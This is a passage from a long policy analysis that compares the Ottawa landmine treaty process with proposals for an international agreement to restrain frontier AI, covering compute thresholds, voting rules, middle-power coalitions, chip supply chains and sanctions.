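MIRI's answer is to presume that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That makes the ban enforceable, but only by turning it back into a limit on compute. A fast-moving conference could still put the ban in the first article as the treaty's purpose. The treaty would also need numerical compute limits, though, and unlike the ban, those would go out of date.

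### What 14 months means in AI

A device that counted as an anti-personnel mine in October 1996 still counted as one in March 1999, so the delay in bringing the treaty into force did not affect its definition. A similar delay would affect the definition in an AI treaty, because AI capabilities change quickly. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed that length doubling every four months.

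Fourteen months allow three and a half such doublings, which make tasks about 11 times longer. The 29 months from the first Ottawa conference to entry into force allow seven and a quarter, which make them about 150 times longer. If the best model at the opening conference could complete, half the time, a programming job that takes a person eight hours, the best model at the signing could do the same with jobs of about 90 hours, a little over two working weeks. By entry into force, the length would be about 1,200 hours, or roughly seven months of full-time work.

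That extrapolation is fragile. If the doubling time were eight months, the growth would be about 3-fold by the signing and 12-fold by entry into force. Equal multiples also may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

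The tasks are also not typical of work. Most have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths in real work, and that the gap between those lengths and the forecasts is widening. A seven-month programming task on the chart may therefore correspond to a much shorter one in an office.

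The trend could also speed up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, which ran from August to October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the published report, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

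None of these objections makes a fixed threshold workable. Even with the slower doubling time, delegates would set the limit with one generation of models in mind, and it would take effect when a later one was in use.

### Writing a treaty that can keep up

The obvious remedy is a threshold that members can change without renegotiating the treaty. The drafts disagree on how often it should change and who should change it. Miotti's draft has members review the thresholds at least once a year in Geneva. Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to revise them as often as every couple of months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the EU lets the European Commission update its threshold without full parliamentary approval.

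MIRI's draft would allow even faster changes. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could block approval. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the treaty from pressure to loosen it. However, a fixed limit becomes looser as algorithms improve, even without a vote, so a veto would help whichever country wanted to train larger models. The mine campaign left the official forums because a single country could block stricter rules there too.

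The web version has a 15-member council that decides by majority, although a single objection could still block changes to the treaty's main articles. A majority could keep the thresholds current, but parliaments would have to ratify a number that other countries might later lower without their consent. Drafters could instead write in a yearly reduction that continues unless members vote to stop it, but they would have to choose the rate from estimates that differ 20-fold.

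An AI treaty could apply provisionally from the day of signing, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty allowed this from ratification. An early start matters more for AI because MIRI's draft gives countries another 120 days after entry into force to find and declare their chips, which is about one more doubling on METR's original chart. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so neither country would want to begin first. It would be easier for states to start with a duty to report large training runs, and MIRI's plan for phasing in its agreement puts advance notice of major runs before any ban.

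States could also start with a framework treaty, agreeing quickly on a purpose, an institution and a reporting duty, then negotiating protocols on harder subjects such as inference or research. The CCW works this way, but its amended mine protocol came into force 31 months after adoption, longer than the whole Ottawa Process took from its first conference to entry into force. Thresholds would therefore do better in a technical annex than in a protocol that every member must ratify. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires less approval for technical changes than for full amendments.

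Governments might also sign sooner if the commitment were temporary. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. He would let a country leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build, whereas MIRI would require 12 months. Finke acknowledges that companies expecting the limits to lapse could spend the term preparing to train larger models as soon as it ended.

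## Who was allowed to vote, and why were the United States' terms refused?

To keep any government at the table from blocking the treaty, Canada and its partners gave votes only to governments that had already promised to support a ban. Without this rule, a tight deadline would not have helped them much.

### How a government got a vote

At the first Ottawa conference, each government chose whether to attend as a supporter of a ban or as an observer. Finland, Greece and Iran went from full participation in Ottawa to observing the Oslo negotiation, while Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Malaysia went from observing to full participation.

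Endorsing the Brussels Declaration of June 1997 became the condition for voting. The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 9 July 1997 addressed to the Secretariat* (1997) reproduces the declaration and lists the 97 states that backed it. Belgium had circulated the text well before the conference, so governments arrived knowing what they were expected to sign. André Mernier, the Belgian ambassador who reported on the talks, said the organisers had set the "credibility level" at 45 states. More than twice that many backed it, out of about 155 present. Mernier also warned that nobody could add exceptions to the core of the ban "without profoundly altering the nature of the Ottawa Process".

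Norway announced draft rules of procedure for Oslo as the Brussels conference ended. According to Maslen and Herby, only states that had formally supported the Declaration could participate and vote. Other states could attend as observers, as could the UN, the ICRC and the ICBL. If the participants could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide. Norway modelled these rules on those used to negotiate the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, so voting on a treaty was not new. Rutherford notes that consensus became standard in international negotiations only during the Cold War, when governments wanted to avoid leaving out large blocs.

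Under the CCW's consensus rule, a government that opposed a ban had good reason to attend, because it could block one. In Oslo, it could join and risk being outvoted, or stay out while the others went ahead. It could still threaten to leave, but that would matter only if the others badly wanted its signature.

Russia, which observed the Oslo talks, complained in its closing statement that the treaty ignored the "legitimate interests" of states that had not taken part in full. Any of these states could have had a vote by backing the Declaration, but that meant accepting in advance the ban they objected to. Supporters could reply that the treaty would bind only the states that signed it, but this was not entirely reassuring, because supporters also wanted to set a standard for everyone. Rutherford suggests that customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, may be the best way to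 bind the major powers.

The admission test was also easy to pass. Australia, Japan and the United States were not among the 97 states that signed the Declaration in Brussels in June, but Velin lists them as full participants in Oslo, presumably because they endorsed it over the summer. Venezuela had signed in Brussels but still wanted the right to use mines if its security came under serious threat. The Declaration kept out governments that openly opposed a ban, but the conference had to rely on the two-thirds rule to deal with those that supported one with exceptions.

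Campaigners had no vote, but some took part in the negotiations. At least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included a representative of a non-governmental organisation in their delegations. Velin reports that some of these representatives acted as full diplomats in negotiating the article on helping affected countries, a role that was extremely unusual for campaigners in arms control.

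### How Selebi ran the Oslo conference

Selebi, the chair, represented South Africa at the Conference on Disarmament, so he knew firsthand how a consensus forum could stall. The delegates elected him by acclamation and adopted the rules of procedure by consensus, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* (1997). He divided the work among the plenary, a committee of all the delegations, and smaller groups under "Friends of the Chair", who sought agreement on particular issues.

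Delegates submitted at least 57 amendments but never voted on any of them. Instead, Selebi and the Friends of the Chair judged what most delegations wanted. Rutherford argues that the mere possibility of a vote deterred states from trying to weaken the ban, since a delegation needed to know that many others would support it before it proposed anything. Nobody recorded each country's position, so nobody can say how close any of the decisions were.

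African states, including Angola and Mozambique, made up roughly a third of the participants and wanted an immediate ban with no exceptions. With a few allies, they could have stopped any concession to the United States from winning a two-thirds majority. Velin writes that they were numerous enough to do this alone, but her list names 26 African participants, and it would have taken 31 votes to defeat an amendment if all 90 participating states had voted. They could easily have found the other five votes among the countries that had been steering the process.

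When the American demands dominated the news coverage, Selebi complained to reporters that CNN treated the world "as if it has one capital". He told them to look at what the treaty meant to the hundred countries that supported it.

### What the United States asked for

On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened, the White House announced that the United States would take part and hoped to sign in December (Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Decision to Join Ottawa Process on Landmines* (1997)). Officials made clear that signing depended on changes to the draft.

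Rutherford describes a take-it-or-leave-it package of five American demands: an exception for Korea, a delay before the treaty took effect, a different definition of an anti-personnel mine, stronger verification, and a right to withdraw in a national emergency. President Clinton later spoke of only two requirements, a transition period and the protection of American anti-tank mines. The difference reflects how the package changed during the talks, though close observers told Velin that the American position had hardly moved in a year and a half.

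**Korea.** The first American proposal would have exempted activities in support of a United Nations command that had concluded an armistice. It did not name Korea, but the Americans had Korea in mind. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, Clinton (1997) said that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers 27 miles from Seoul, and that mines would slow an attack until reinforcements arrived. He said the mines were not part of the humanitarian problem because they lay in clearly marked areas with no villages or civilians. Delegates discussed the exemption at length, in and out of the conference hall, and decided that it was unacceptable.

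In the last stage of the talks, the Americans dropped the permanent exception for Korea and asked for a delay instead. The Independent reported that the proposal would have let any country put off the ban on laying new mines for nine years from signature, until late 2006. Negotiators had been discussing a two-year phase-in. An American official defended the nine years by pointing out that the CCW's mine protocol allowed the same delay, though the United States had complained in 1996 that this was too long.

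The Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper, calculated that the plan could delay compliance by up to 19 years. That figure includes the ten years members have to clear mines already in the ground, so it is longer than the time an army could have kept laying new ones.

A compromise seemed most possible on this demand. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping every demand except a long delay. The ICBL and the governments most committed to a ban denounced the idea. Delegates considered a transition period that any state could use, but the United States thought the version on offer was inadequate, and the conference dropped it.

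Three American mixed systems scattered anti-tank mines together with anti-personnel mines to protect them from enemy soldiers. The draft treaty allowed anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices. After other delegations rejected a direct exemption for the American weapons, the United States proposed counting any device "near" an anti-tank mine as an anti-handling device, so that its anti-personnel mines would be allowed. One negotiator told Velin that this only relabelled the mines. The conference refused the proposal, and the final text covers only a device that is "part of, linked to, attached to or placed under the mine".

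Clinton complained that the treaty explicitly allowed other countries' anti-tank systems while banning American ones. This was fair in one respect, since both kinds of weapon protect an anti-tank mine by injuring people. But an anti-handling device goes off when someone interferes with the mine, whereas a separate anti-personnel mine can kill someone who is only walking past. The word "near" also had no obvious limit. Clinton added that the American mines destroyed themselves and that, as far as he knew, none had ever harmed a civilian. Even if he was right, the treaty bans mines because of how they go off, and a civilian can still set off a self-destructing mine while it is live.

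**Foreign stockpiles and withdrawal.** The United States also wanted to exempt mines on a member's territory that the member did not own, which would have let its allies go on storing American mines. The conference rejected this. The withdrawal clause it adopted is of little help in an emergency, because a member must give six months' notice and, if it is at war when the six months end, remains bound until the war is over.

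The United States did better on verification, where Germany, Australia and Japan also wanted stronger provisions. The final text includes fact-finding missions, although its verification system is much looser than those of other arms control treaties. France, Germany and the United States also wanted the preamble to mention the Conference on Disarmament, which Mexico and Ireland resisted. As a compromise, the preamble lists it among the places where members would promote the ban. The majority could therefore make concessions on matters that did not affect who could use mines.

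On Tuesday 16 September, the United States asked for 24 hours to consult, and the conference agreed. RFE/RL (1997) reported that when the delegates met again at noon the next day, the American delegation's head, Eric Newsom, announced that he had not found enough support. The conference then approved the text. Clinton said from the White House that he could not "in good conscience" sign it. Velin concludes that the Americans withdrew rather than force a vote they knew they would lose.

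### Why the majority refused

The United States' proposed Korea exception fitted one country, but any state could have used its proposed nine-year delay, including governments that were still laying mines. It would also have been hard to accept American security concerns while rejecting those raised by Venezuela and Kuwait. Senator Patrick Leahy, who led the campaign against mines in the US Congress, said that an agreement that works by stigmatising a weapon "cannot have different standards for different nations".

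Accepting the United States' terms would also have brought in only one major power. Delegates in Oslo said privately that China and Russia would not sign any unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future, whatever the conference conceded to Washington. The treaty could take effect without the United States.

Some participants doubted that the Americans would have signed. Michael Leveck of the Vietnam Veterans of America, a group in the American ban campaign, told The Spokesman-Review that the administration had never offered anything the other countries could accept and probably knew it. This is hard to reconcile with Clinton's statement that the military chiefs modified their position three times to make a signature possible, but both could be true if the changes were hard for the Pentagon to accept and still too small for the other countries.

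### Was it the right decision?

The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* quotes Axworthy as saying that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation and now had a treaty with no loopholes. The ICRC had made the underlying argument in Brussels. Clear rules are easier to promote and carry out than complicated ones, it said in *International Conference for the Total Prohibition of Anti-personnel Mines* (1997), so more states accept them over time, even if some refuse at first.

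Rutherford finds a precedent in the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, which the Hague conference adopted by majority vote. Britain wanted an exception for colonial wars against people it called "savages". Another delegate objected that soldiers would then need two cartridge belts, and the majority refused. The bullet ban still became customary law. The same conference also banned poison gas shells and dropping explosives from balloons, but those bans did not prevent the gas attacks of the First World War or the bombing of cities from aircraft. A simple rule without exceptions evidently lasts better when armies can do without the weapon.

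A British diplomat told the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, that the treaty would have been stronger if the Americans had felt able to sign. Australia's foreign minister noted that several major users and producers would not take part, and Japan wanted an agreement that included them. The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines* estimated that the countries planning to stay away held more than half the world's population. According to the Arms Control Association, nearly three-quarters of the expected signatories had no mine problem of their own.

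The best argument for granting the United States a delay is that it would have been temporary. On the day he refused to sign, Clinton ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives that would let it stop using anti-personnel mines everywhere except Korea by 2003, and to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006. That was almost the timetable he had asked for in Oslo. If the conference had granted it, the United States would have had a legal duty to stop. A later president could abandon Clinton's plan, and the United States has still not joined the treaty.

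The nine-year delay would have done the treaty less lasting harm than the word "near", which would have left a permanent gap in the definition. But Clinton also insisted on protecting the anti-tank systems, so accepting the delay alone might not have been enough. The delay would also have let other members keep laying mines until 2006, and the countries where those mines would have ended up were the most opposed to it. Given what delegates knew in September 1997, the refusal was reasonable, though it meant losing the one major outsider that seriously tried to join.

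### Depth against breadth

Every treaty involves a choice between depth (how much its members must change their behaviour) and breadth (how many of the states that matter join). A stricter rule usually loses some of the states whose behaviour it would have changed most.

The number of countries that join a treaty matters less than how much of the problem they account for. Suppose ten countries each lay 1,000 mines a year, and all ten would accept a 20 per cent cut but only six would accept a ban. The cut would stop 2,000 mines a year from being laid and the ban would stop 6,000, so the ban is better, even with fewer members. But if the six willing countries laid only 100 mines each and the other four laid 2,000 each, the cut would stop 1,720 mines a year and the ban only 600.

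The CCW shows that weak terms do not necessarily attract many countries to a treaty. In 1996 it had fewer than half as many parties as the Mine Ban Treaty had signatories in its first days. Many small and mine-affected countries saw little point in joining a treaty that barely helped them. The Mine Ban Treaty's stricter terms drove away the major military powers but attracted almost every other country.

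How many countries a treaty needs also depends on how much harm those outside it can do to its members. Rutherford points out that a violation of a mine ban would not fundamentally threaten a country's security, whereas a secret nuclear or biological weapons programme could. Canada lost little by giving up mines while Russia kept them. If an outsider's weapon could endanger every member, as some people fear frontier AI could, a government might reasonably refuse strict limits until its rivals accepted them too.

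A treaty can also start with broad membership and become stricter, or start strict and gain members. The CCW's parties took the first route and needed 16 years to agree on tighter mine rules. The negotiators in Oslo took the second and made their ban difficult to weaken later. A country that joins the Mine Ban Treaty late cannot attach reservations, and changing the text takes a two-thirds vote of the members. Clinton said in September 1997 that his offer still stood, but once the treaty was in force, accepting it would have required two-thirds of the members to vote to weaken their own ban.

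## Can a treaty without the United States and China restrain frontier AI?

The governments negotiating in Oslo could let the United States leave because a mine ban was useful without it. Each army that gave up its mines stopped laying new ones, whatever the United States did. An AI treaty with similar membership might achieve much less, because the countries most likely to sign it build hardly any frontier AI.

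### Why abstention would change so little

The strongest objection to copying the Ottawa Process is that an AI treaty might not work without the United States and China. Dozens of countries had made or laid mines, so each government that joined the Mine Ban Treaty removed part of the problem, and clearing its land protected its own people.

Frontier AI comes mostly from two countries. ECFR's *Capability club*, a commentary from a European think tank, puts their share of the world's supercomputing capacity at around 90 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 machines, gives the United States about 75 per cent of total performance and China 15. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which is newer and based on customs records, gives a lower estimate. It finds that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, or 82 per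 cent together.

Other countries also have few frontier projects to stop. According to ECFR, the United States and China released 73 leading models in 2024, and the rest of the world released 13. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below 10²⁶ operations, California's legal threshold for a frontier model. A ban at that level would not restrict their current work. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would probably affect Mistral, but the American companies, which it would affect far more, would be outside the treaty.

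The objection also depends on MIRI's claim that a single careless project outside an agreement could cancel the caution of every country inside it. That is why the draft by Scher and colleagues puts the United States and China in charge from the start. If the claim is right, 150 countries could comply fully with an AI treaty and still face almost as much danger as before. Of the objection's claims, this one is the most open to dispute, because it fits some of the feared harms from AI much better than others.

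### Additive and best-shot problems

In an additive problem, the total harm is the sum of what everyone contributes, so each state that holds back reduces the harm by its share. Mines are close to additive. Suppose 50 armies each lay 50,000 mines a year, for a total of 2.5 million, the estimate for the mid-1990s. If 40 of them stop, armies lay 2 million fewer mines a year, unless the other ten start laying more.

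If the harm from AI were also additive and proportional to compute, and the United States and China held 90 per cent of the world's compute, a complete stop by every other country would reduce the harm by 10 per cent. On Epoch AI's figures, it would reduce it by 18 per cent. A coalition holding half of those other countries' compute would reduce it by 5 to 9 per cent, and by less if companies moved the work to American data centres.

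In a best-shot problem, the outcome depends on the largest single effort. Economists usually apply the term to benefits such as a new vaccine, where one laboratory's success is enough for everyone. Superintelligence would have the same structure if the first project to build it changed the whole world. Preventing that would be a weakest-link problem, because safety would depend on the least restrained developer.

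Suppose the largest American project uses 50 units of compute, the largest Chinese one 10, and the largest anywhere else 2. If danger depends on the size of the largest project, a treaty that stopped every country except the United States and China would not reduce the danger, because the largest project would still use 50 units. If only the United States stopped, the largest would use 10, but not for long. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that performance has doubled every nine months, and at that rate the Chinese project would reach 50 units in about 21 months.

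A treaty without the United States and China could still reduce the risk somewhat by keeping middle powers out of the race. Suppose each frontier project independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. With five projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41 per cent, and a sixth project raises it to 47 per cent. A treaty could avoid that increase by keeping middle powers from starting the sixth. They might otherwise do so, since ECFR wants the EU to lead them in pooling money to develop their own frontier models.

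Many present harms from AI are closer to additive. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself, or an app that makes fake sexual images, does its damage in a particular country, and that country can restrict its use. Schwab and colleagues summarise the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that middle powers should concentrate on how companies and public bodies deploy AI. A treaty could reasonably cover deployment, though it would not restrict the training of frontier models. Schwab and colleagues also point out that such harms depend partly on developers' choices during training. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning.

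### An agreement that penalises outsiders

If the members' own restraint achieves so little, a treaty has to change what American and Chinese developers do. The Ottawa Process put no penalties on outsiders. The United States refused to sign and kept trading with Canada as before, and the pressure on it came through publicity and reputation. Most proposals for a middle-power AI treaty rely on economic pressure, which is much more likely to provoke a response.

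The most ambitious of them is a design for an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. Its designers argue that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence, and that siding with a superpower means trusting it to control the technology and then to respect its allies' sovereignty. The agreement would rely on a system of inspections like MIRI's and add a way to press reluctant countries to join that system.

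The treaty would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. The Mine Ban Treaty needed ratification by any 40 states, but a treaty that relies on trade needs members with enough trade to withhold. The threshold would also let governments show they were willing to join before they took on the treaty's burdens or provoked Washington and Beijing.

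The population test is hard to pass. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia produce roughly 30 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates but have less than a tenth of the world's people. To pass, they would need India, which has chosen light rules for AI according to ECFR, or about four countries the size of Brazil or Indonesia. Even a coalition that met the GDP test would have a much smaller economy than the United States and China, which together produce more than 40 per cent of world GDP.

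After activation, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the inspection system pursued more dangerous research, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut off all economic ties. The agreement would state in advance which research triggers which penalty, so that members would act together and outsiders would know the limits.

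The designers expect the coalition to grow because each new member would make membership more valuable and staying outside a greater disadvantage. One superpower might eventually join to damage the other, and the last one outside would face isolation. This is possible, but the coalition would first have to grow large enough to attract a superpower, and its early members would have to bear the burdens of membership until then.

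The designers cite trade restrictions in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents, but the United States, Russia and China all belong to those treaties. MIRI's examples of how the world treats countries that pursue dangerous technology are North Korea and Iran. In both cases great powers were punishing much weaker states, and North Korea still got nuclear weapons. Middle powers, by contrast, would be sanctioning the countries that supply their chips and cloud services and, in many cases, their military protection.

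Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that even a mild effort by middle powers to build up their own AI capacity would lead the United States to retaliate. It could add licence conditions to advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, threaten tariffs on semiconductors, or use security relationships to discourage governments from taking part. A coalition formed to stop American companies from training models could face stronger retaliation.

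The designers say that joint action would spread any retaliation across all members, but the retaliating country chooses its targets. If Washington imposed tariffs that cost one member of a ten-country coalition $50 billion a year, the cost would be $5 billion each only if the other nine compensated that member. Without compensation, the targeted government would have a strong reason to leave, and Washington could offer to lift the tariffs if it did. One of the designers has acknowledged that the first version of the plan did not address this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might keep members in, but would also make governments more cautious about joining.

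A better remedy might be a mutual guarantee. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* suggests economic security agreements, loosely modelled on NATO, whose members commit to respond jointly when one of them faces tariff pressure. There is some evidence that joint resistance can work. When President Trump threatened to take Greenland and put tariffs on anyone who stood in his way, European governments backed Denmark and said they were ready to respond on trade. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* reports that he then settled for an enhanced security pact. It also credits a strong reaction in the financial markets, so Europe's threat was not the only cause. Trump could also drop Greenland without losing anything the United States already had, whereas the country would lose its lead in AI if it halted frontier training.

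The agreement's most dangerous provision would treat the worst kinds of AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. Members could then claim a right to use force in self-defence. The designers justify this by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, but a country that automated AI research could pull so far ahead that nobody could deter it, so its rivals would have to act before it finished.

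The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. Training a model is far from being either an armed attack or an imminent one. Middle powers could agree to call it an attack, but that would not bind the United States or China, which would probably regard a strike on a data centre as the start of a war. Both have nuclear weapons, while Britain and France are the only likely treaty members that do.

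The provision could also do harm. Outsiders cannot easily tell how dangerous a training run is, so a government might attack on bad intelligence. Even without an attack, a superpower that expected one would have good reason to hide its data centres and put them under military protection, which would make inspection harder. Governments that might have signed an agreement on trade could also refuse one that seemed to commit them to endorsing a war. Dropping the provision would make the treaty easier to join but leave it with nothing stronger than an embargo.

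The designers say an embargo may not be enough, because they expect a superpower that believes superintelligence is close to accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. Sanctions would therefore have to begin well before that point, when the danger would be hardest to demonstrate to the voters paying for them.

### Chips, factories and cloud access

Pressure on hardware seems more promising than general sanctions, because frontier training depends on chips that very few companies can make. MIRI describes a supply chain in which American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. Those plants use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for the high-speed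 memory that the chips need.

MIRI argues that a coalition controlling these links could restrain frontier AI without including every country. Its members would gather their chips in monitored data centres and check how customers used them, so that outsiders could not rent the computing power remotely. They would refuse to sell outsiders chips or chipmaking equipment, and the outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. Members would also ban their citizens from funding, hosting or teaching the forbidden research anywhere, and would pay AI researchers to move into safer work. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing power for approved uses.

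The plan assumes that the United States and China are members. Without them, the coalition would lose most of the chip designers and the country that holds most of the chips. It could keep the Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips, but it could keep TSMC only if Taiwan took part. Taiwan relies on American arms to deter a Chinese invasion, so it is among the least likely places to embargo the United States.

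Even a complete embargo would restrain the United States slowly. If the performance of the leading machines would otherwise double every nine months, an 18-month supply cut would leave it at a quarter of the expected level. But developers could keep training with the chips they had, and their algorithms would keep improving. At the lowest estimate quoted earlier, a threefold gain each year, the same chips would do the work of about five times as many after 18 months. The models would still get better, though more slowly than with new chips.

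The Dutch company ASML is the best case for middle-power leverage, since no other company makes EUV machines. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested whether this monopoly gave the Netherlands any influence over Washington. Dylan, who formerly led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the 2022–24 negotiations, in which the United States wanted the Dutch to stop selling older lithography machines to China.

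The Dutch seemed to benefit from restricting exports later than the United States did. Washington restricted its own equipment makers first, and an American official publicly said this showed that it had "skin in the game". The Dutch government waited until June 2023 to announce controls it had agreed to in January, and then let ASML keep shipping machines for months. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

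Dylan's interviews suggested otherwise. The Dutch and American governments had agreed the slow timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of the export licences after the Americans objected to the shipments. The United States could also have used a rule that lets it control foreign goods made with American technology. None of the former American officials Dylan interviewed cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. Their main reason was that the Biden administration valued its alliances, so a country dealing with a different president can't count on the same restraint.

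Dylan attributes this to ASML's dependence on the United States. ASML makes its EUV machines under an American licence, gets their light source from its San Diego subsidiary, and uses chips designed with American software. The Dutch could hurt the United States by stopping deliveries, but this would wreck their most important technology company. He concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the larger country cannot easily replace what the middle power controls, would lose more than the middle power from a cut-off, and could not force it to give way by escalating. The Netherlands met only the first condition.

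The study is a preview of a longer paper and is based on a few weeks of research. It examined the Dutch government resisting an American demand, and the Dutch never threatened to withhold anything. It is still useful evidence, because an AI treaty would call for the Netherlands to make a much more aggressive demand of the United States.

A group might do better than the Dutch did alone. *The Future's Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, describes a coalition that would combine ASML with Korean memory, Japanese chip-making equipment, German industrial data, British expertise, and energy from Canada and Norway. He argues that each asset is fragile alone but that together they could provide a strong negotiating position, and that nobody has yet tried this. Pooling the assets would make them much harder to replace. It would do less to limit escalation, since most of these countries are American allies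 and depend on American processors.

The leverage would also be stronger against China than against the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. A coalition that included South Korea could therefore hold China back considerably. The same embargo on both superpowers might mainly lengthen the American lead, and the largest project, which is the one that matters in a best-shot problem, would continue.

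Smuggling also weakens chip controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. That happened under American enforcement, which reaches further than any middle power's. The bottlenecks may not last, either. ORF Middle East cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had developed its own prototype EUV machine. The prototype was not yet commercially viable, but the embargo gives China a strong reason to keep working on it.

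### Conditional access to markets

Middle powers could instead require companies to accept safety rules before selling AI in their countries. A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint after the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, argued that a coalition could do this without beating the superpowers at building AI. It could open its markets of billions of people, and their schools, hospitals, courts and power grids, only to companies that made measurable commitments. Companies would have to disclose their training data and energy use, report failures, and submit to independent tests before their systems were used in sensitive fields such as policing.

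This resembles ordinary product regulation, so it would be harder for Washington to describe as an attack. It would also put pressure directly on companies, which care about sales even when their governments do not. But companies will comply only while the market is worth more to them than the cost of complying.

Suppose an American developer earns $60 billion a year, $15 billion of it from the coalition's members. It would probably accept independent tests costing $1 billion a year to keep those sales. If the coalition told it to stop training larger models, and it expected to lose most of its future business to competitors as a result, it would give up the $15 billion rather than comply. The coalition could improve its chances by applying the same rule to every company, so that a developer would not fall behind the others by complying. A developer might still refuse if it thought a rival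 could do without the coalition's customers.

Companies can also keep separate arrangements for different countries. EU data-protection law influenced firms worldwide because they had to rebuild their systems to comply and had no reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for European customers, so the stricter rules have little effect elsewhere. A rule that changes the model itself is an exception. They also cite the view that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the whole model, and that the cost of making a special version for Europe would make the code a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

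That suggests the coalition should set conditions on how a company trains and secures its models, because a company could more easily meet conditions on the finished product in the coalition's market alone. Someone would also have to check compliance with the training conditions inside the company, probably in the United States. If a developer used its best model only for its own research, the coalition would have no product to keep off its market, although that model might be among the most dangerous.

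Brookings points out that Chinese developers publish models close to the frontier for download, so anyone can get them very cheaply. A ministry could refuse to buy such a model, but it could not easily stop a company from running one on its own computers.

The United States has also shown that it will cut off foreign customers itself. Brookings reports that in June 2026 an export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. If a middle power threatened to stop buying American AI, Washington might worry less about the lost sales than the companies would. Carrying out the threat would also leave the country's own hospitals and businesses without the tools.

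### What middle powers want from their leverage

Most people who urge middle powers to use these advantages want them to secure access to frontier AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recommends that a country find a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut it off. It argues that this would be valuable in almost any future, and most valuable if progress is fast and the best systems are far ahead of cheap alternatives. The coalition that guywj describes would also bargain for access. A government that wants its companies to have the best American model has little reason to demand a ban on building better ones.

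Forethought, a research group, recommends nearly the opposite of a coalition to restrain AI. It thinks the United States will probably develop superintelligence first but might need help to beat China. Liberal democracies with some influence over AI should therefore provide that help and use it to bargain. This would avoid a confrontation with Washington, and it would put their machines, memory chips and talent behind the largest AI project.

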